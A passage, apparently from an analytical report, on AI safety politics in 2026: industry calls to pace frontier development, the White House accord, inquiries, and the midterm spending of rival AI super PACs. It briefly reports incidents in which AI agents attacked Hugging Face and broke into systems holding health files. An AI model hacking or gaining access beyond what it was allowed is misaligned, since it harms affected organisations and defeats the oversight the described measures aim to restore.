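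OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

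Amodei's essay followed three days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and the growing part that AI plays in building its own successors. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
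- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and deal with the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers.

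Amodei also wrote that the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. The institute's request failed, but three and a half years later the heads of leading companies supported a milder measure, after incidents involving their own AI agents gave them a reason to.

### What company support gives a minority, and what it costs

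Company opposition helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024, so company support removes one of the larger obstacles to a law. People who work at the companies can also provide a kind of evidence that outside groups cannot. An employee who has worked with unreleased models is hard to dismiss as an alarmist with no technical knowledge, and a chief scientist who asks for limits appears to speak against his employer's interest.

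The companies can also take over the discussion. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, and six technology executives negotiated with the White House. The safety faction gained mostly indirectly. For example, Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation that could place evaluators inside companies. That would give a safety non-profit far better access than it has ever had, but the companies could end the arrangement unless a law required it.

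Critics have long suspected that leading firms ask for rules to burden their rivals, and events in 2026 gave them new grounds for suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering. The company was also spending on the congressional elections. Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing. Alberto also thought that two American companies were far enough ahead to slow down without losing their position. Amodei himself said that an advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers need not lose their commercial lead. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination.

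Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years, even when people accused it of "regulatory capture", and that it accepted the first step without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he added that the company had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace the frontier. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws. A company that wanted only convenient rules would have good reason to support such preemption.

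The objection is more convincing for some rules than for others. Tighter controls on chip sales to China, which Amodei also wants, would hurt Anthropic's foreign competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. Audits cost small companies proportionally more unless the law exempts them, as the FRONTIER Act would by covering only developers of the largest models. A limit on how fast the frontier advances should hurt the leading companies most, because those behind them could keep catching up.

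Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint. thezvi thinks that the best practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up the AI race by trying to lead it. If legislators treat Anthropic's proposals as the strictest that are reasonable, its support could make stricter rules harder to get.

### What governments did

| Response | Highest level reached | Position by early December 2026 |
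|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Agenda, with voluntary promises | Companies had agreed to dates for hiring auditors and adopting standards |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Institution | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Agenda; could lead to enforcement of existing law | Investigation |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Agenda | Investigation |
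| US–China dialogue, 25 September | Institution, in a weak form | A channel for reporting incidents and a promise of further talks |
| Australian parliamentary hearing and government plan | Agenda, with a binding rule promised | Regulator proposed but not yet law |

Trump at first rejected any new safeguard. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". This was consistent with his administration's position in February, when the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent.

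On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. The signatories promised four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee. One promise was to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The companies' commitments to Biden in 2023 had covered cyber risks in general, so this more specific promise very probably reflects the summer's incidents.

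Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

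Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. If the companies keep to this timetable, the accord will have changed their conduct more than the promises of 2023 did, but nobody can penalise a company that misses the deadlines.

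An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. If so, the attack cannot have caused the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump created that body to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. Ferguson is therefore promoting an industry that his agency is investigating.

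Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in early September. His party loses its majority in January, but Democrats have said their own investigations will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. AP's 4 December survey of the debate, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), mentions no finding or penalty from the Senate or the Federal Trade Commission.

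The dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It partly matches what the employees had requested two months earlier, since it is international and has American government support. But the employees wanted tools for controlling the pace of AI research, while the two governments agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and to more talks. The leaders also had trade and military matters to settle. The incidents gave them a plausible reason to include AI, and the Chinese press's hostility to Amodei's essay evidently did not stop them.

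Australia's Parliament held a hearing after the Medicare breach, and in November Anthony Albanese promised a regulator and compulsory safeguards, which went further than anything the American government had accepted. Albanese had a local reason to act, because the break-in involved Australian health files and a foreign company that took three months to report it. He also had the means, because an Australian prime minister normally controls the lower house.

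### Why promises came before statutes

Starting an inquiry or signing an accord takes far fewer people than passing a law. Hawley could start an inquiry almost alone, and the accord needed only Trump and six executives who already had safety teams. A federal law needed to pass both houses of Congress, where Republican leaders had concentrated on innovation, and be signed by Trump, who had just rejected guardrails. The incidents also became public a few months before the November elections, when members had little time for a long and complicated bill.

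Legislators did not agree on a remedy either, and their proposals rest on different ideas of what went wrong. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want companies to be liable when their agents hack someone. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. In early December, AP still found no clear consensus on which of these proposals could become law.

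Preemption further divided supporters of regulation, and members of Congress competed over who should write the rules. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

The harm was also small and hard to picture. Parents who had lost a child after conversations with a chatbot could tell legislators their story, whereas the attack on Hugging Face inconvenienced a company and led to a long technical report. The accord may also have reduced the pressure to regulate, since a senator who disliked regulation could now say that the companies had agreed to outside audits.

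Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, suggested to AP that Democrats might do well to fit their bills to the legislative framework the White House published in March. The aims AP lists are protecting children, restraining electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. None of them concerns loss of control, so the White House was still far from the safety faction's main demand.

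### What was ready before July

Much of what governments discussed in the autumn predated the incidents. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of what the models could do in cyberattacks. On 4 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published before the attack, argued that governments should be able to intervene in the release of dangerous systems.

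The strongest response anywhere also relied on powers that legislators had approved years before the incidents. The European Commission's powers to question developers began in August, as the AI Act had scheduled. The Commission sent developers formal questions about security that month and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

Some demands became tougher after the incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Safety groups had given up similar provisions in California a year earlier to get Newsom to sign SB 53. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so the groups could have regained those provisions but lost SB 53. In the House, the FRONTIER Act now lets the commerce secretary suspend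 the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

State legislatures passed laws sooner. Crowell & Moring's October article attributes a wave of state laws partly to recent breaches by AI agents, and mentions safety audits in Illinois and a new process in California for approving AI auditors. California legislators had already debated independent audits twice before the summer, since both SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 included them.

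Without the incidents, the FRONTIER Act and the European questions about security would probably still have existed. The White House accord would have been less likely, or at least vaguer about models entering outside systems, and Australia would probably have kept its institute without proposing a regulator so soon. Without the proposals prepared earlier, governments would still have reacted to the incidents, but more would probably have treated them as ordinary computer crime.

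Public opinion has helped the safety groups, though it is hard to say how much the incidents shaped it. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but one poll cannot show whether they already thought so in June. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It has a budget of at least a million dollars and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had started passing their own laws.

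## The 2026 elections: money, voters and a new Congress

Until 2026 the safety faction had mostly tried to persuade people already in office. It then also spent heavily to influence the elections of 3 November 2026, when Americans chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Its opponents did the same, and both sides used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

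### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future opened in August 2025. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. The group wants light rules and a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase that NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws.

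The organisers copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who distrusted cryptocurrency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A super PAC that defeats one prominent politician can frighten many others without spending money against them. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, said members of both parties feared the AI industry would do the same.

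Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First as the safety faction's response to Leading the Future. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" that obliged safety advocates to enter elections. The Public First network wants transparency from frontier AI companies and controls on chip exports, and it opposes preemption of state laws, according to HR NEWS (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action.

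Each network had one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and their advertisements often didn't mention AI. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) describes an advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Candidates who win with such advertisements learn very little about what voters want done about AI.

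Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. It thought spending there did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In a district that one party dominates, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Public First also spent mostly in primaries, and several of the candidates it backed had worked on AI policy. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

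### What the filings confirm

Super PACs must report their income and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Both networks announced much larger totals than their filings show.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced as raised | $140 million | $80 million |
| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | about $76 million | about $30 million by 30 September |
| Reported or claimed as spent | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
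| Spent directly on federal candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Part of that spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC records, puts the total for the group's super PACs at $80.8 million. That figure seems to count $5 million twice, first when donors gave it to the main committee and again when the committee passed it to its Democratic arm. Without the transfer, the total is about $76 million. Some of the remaining gap may be money for an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and some may be pledges that donors didn't keep. Brockman, for instance, backed out of a second gift of $25 million.

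The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so its super PACs had used about $56 million. This fits the figure of at least $54 million in a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Of the $56 million, $37.3 million was direct spending for or against federal candidates. The rest would include spending on staff, consultants and state contests, such as the race for governor of Florida.

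Public First's own figure of more than $63 million is harder to check. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows $18.5 million of direct spending by its Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows $7.9 million by its Republican one. The network also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. The remaining $30 million-plus probably went on staff and on issue advertising by the non-profit. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that such a group doesn't have to disclose what it has raised or spent until it files an annual tax report. Leading the Future spent more on candidates according to the filings, but Public First spent more overall according to the networks' broader totals.

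About $24 million of the $30 million that reached Public First's super PACs came from its non-profit, most of whose donors are unknown. Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, but the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that they hid who they paid. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports the allegation that more than 90 per cent of the spending by two of these super PACs went through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

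Neither network was among the very largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, along with emergency plans that might include a kill switch. He also wanted to tax AI use and shares in frontier companies, and pay the proceeds to people whose work AI had displaced.

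Leading the Future made Bores its first target and, up to the primary, opposed no other candidate. An early advertisement said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Other advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts from the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of those contracts, and pointed out that one of its founders had donated to Leading the Future.

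The network spent about $8.2 million against him. Super PACs supporting him spent nearly $21 million: $15.0 million from Public First's Democratic arm, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, which AI workers and people close to effective altruism supported. Published totals for the race vary with the date and the committees included. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks in October (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Adding the smaller groups and later filings brings the total to about $29 million.

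On 23 June Micah Lasher won with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg was third with 11.

Lasher had large advantages unrelated to AI. He was a protégé of Nadler and had been policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10 per cent and Lasher's at 61 when Leading the Future entered the race, and at 31 and 68 the day before the vote.

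Bores therefore did better than traders had expected, perhaps because the attacks made him nationally known. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April and no more than four behind in several polls in May, some of which had him ahead. The advertisements supporting him may also explain the improvement, since much of Public First's money came late. This evidence does not establish that the industry defeated him or that his supporters' money made an AI safety candidate electable.

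The winner, Lasher, was not the candidate the industry wanted. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and wage insurance for workers. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested after the race, and Brockman then dropped his second gift. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

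### Forty-one of 48, and ten of 17

In the days after the vote, Bloomberg counted 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85 per cent) and ten among Public First's 17 (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, so its final total must be between 41 and 43 winners (85 to 90 per cent).

These rates depend mainly on which candidates each network picked. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight with an even chance could expect 42 winners without spending anything. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and most of those it backed in competitive seats lost. Its affiliates spent about $5 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data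 Center Darline", defeated her.

Public First's lower rate reflects the national swing to the Democrats. According to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, it had entered 11 primary races, and every candidate it supported except Bores had won. But its Republican arm had spent nearly $8 million, almost all of it to help Republicans who then ran in a bad year for their party.

The contest for Florida's 25th district shows why a network's win-loss record is a poor measure of its influence. Public First spent about $1.6 million to help Scott Singer win the Republican nomination. In November he lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. The result improves Leading the Future's record and damages Public First's, but the swing against Republicans explains it at least as well as anything either network did.

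Public First's money may have mattered more in North Carolina, where Foushee narrowly won her primary after the network spent $1.6 million supporting her, but nobody can know how she would have done without it.

Winning candidates may also ignore the donors who paid for advertisements supporting them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California stayed closer to the network's position, stressing innovation and competitiveness.

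### Wiener and Rutinel

Two legislators who wrote well-known state AI laws won seats in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will succeed Nancy Pelosi in San Francisco. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. His election gives the safety faction a member of Congress who has already written and passed a law on catastrophic risk. He had represented the city in the state senate for nearly ten years, so Public First's $3 million is far from the only explanation for his victory.

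Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district from the Republican Gabe Evans, against whom Public First had spent about $600,000. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign, but the Colorado law he is known for dealt with discrimination by AI systems, which the safety faction has never treated as its main concern. The network's money therefore helped a candidate from the side of the AI debate that worries about present harms. The seat was competitive, and it was a very good year for Democrats.

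Neither victory is a new rule. At most the faction gained access, and a better chance of getting its subject on the agenda.

### What voters told pollsters

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polls are a better guide to an election than surveys of all adults because they only include people who voted. But the pollsters did not ask which harm people had in mind, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction would have given the same answer.

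Exit polling also found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Just before the election, HR NEWS had reported that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true because people often say a subject matters when a pollster asks about it alone, but choose prices or health care when they have to rank several. The 56 per cent figure also covers AI and data centres together, so it does not show how many voters cared about the models themselves.

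Other polls suggest broad support for regulation. Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The Gallup question did include a trade-off, but not a personal one such as giving up a job or a product.

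People can support regulation without fearing a loss of control over AI. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that the share concerned about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. People worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job losses. International averages are weak evidence about American voters after the incidents of summer 2026, but the fall suggests that hostility to AI doesn't always mean support for the safety faction.

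In a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, the Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Campaigners who talk about extinction may therefore convince people without moving them to act.

### Data centres, jobs and catastrophic risk

Anger about AI in 2026 often stemmed from local data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water and which residents blamed for higher bills. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who used the issue to defeat Republican incumbents. One was Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake had helped to remove him.

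This anger can help the safety faction by making industry money less attractive to politicians. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending on this issue. The anger also brings in residents' groups and workers, who have the numbers the faction lacks. Developers need data centres to train frontier models, so a halt to construction could slow them down, although they could still build elsewhere and use the computers they already have.

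But the remedies are different. Cheaper electricity, local planning controls or wage insurance could satisfy many angry voters without anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities. A legislator who has voted to restrict data centres can say he has stood up to the AI companies, and may feel no need to vote for audits as well. Lasher's platform was closer to these everyday concerns than Bores's. His victory is weak evidence that such concerns can displace concern about catastrophic risk, because he also had other advantages.

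Talking about catastrophe seems less likely to crowd out concern about present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

Party politics is also a risk for the faction. Democrats gained by presenting Republicans as allies of the technology industry, while Public First had tried to build support in both parties. The swing that brought Wiener and Rutinel to Washington also defeated several Republicans the network had hoped to work with.

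Some politicians combined the two kinds of concern. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff spoke of technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". Ossoff may run for president in 2028, and a few years earlier a politician in his position would probably have avoided the phrase.

### Is Public First industry money too?

Critics see the contest between the networks as a quarrel between AI companies. Citation Needed's *Public First* says Anthropic is the network's main funder and reports suspicions that the company is promoting policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for staff, customers and investors, and both planned to go public. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million to the network's lead super PAC, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000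 from Jan Leike.

The replies to this criticism are partly convincing. Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used on elections. When Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That was a quarter of the total, so "chief funder" is right only if no other donor gave more. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) also names a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000, neither of whom would gain anything from helping a competitor.

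The condition on Anthropic's gift matters less than it seems, because if the company pays for public education, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The network could weaken the suspicion by naming those donors, but it has not. Large personal gifts from Anthropic staff don't prove that they wanted to help their employer, since many of them joined because they were worried about AI. But their shares would gain from rules that suited the company. The network's candidates did at least support duties that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

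The criticism is strongest on democratic grounds. Through both networks, a few people who had become rich from AI could influence who would regulate it. Their super PACs had names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, so voters could not easily tell that AI donors had paid for the advertisements.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will take over the committees of both houses, where most AI bills have stalled so far. Ted Cruz, who promoted the moratorium on state laws as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, will lose that post. If Democrats follow seniority, Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the 2024 bill to establish the American AI safety institute in law, will replace him. In the House, Frank Pallone was the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce when the outgoing Congress began, and Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on Science. Pallone fought the moratorium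 in 2025. Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because she thought the evidence did not yet justify its concern with extreme risks, so Democratic chairs will not always side with the safety faction.

Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. This applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, and the FRONTIER Act, the bill to oversee the largest developers. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, Lori Trahan will have a chance to start from her November outline, which would let states keep stricter laws.

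Democrats' announced priorities only partly match the faction's. Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Shortly before the election, progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies if their shares collapse. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Of these promises, only the federal standards would clearly apply to developers of frontier models.

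Opponents need much less than a majority to stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network still has about $20 million and intends to spend again in 2028.

Investigations are easier, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the other party's votes. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply paper for all the subpoenas. Committees could use subpoenas to obtain incident records and test results that companies now share only voluntarily, but a subpoena cannot force a company to change or withdraw a model.
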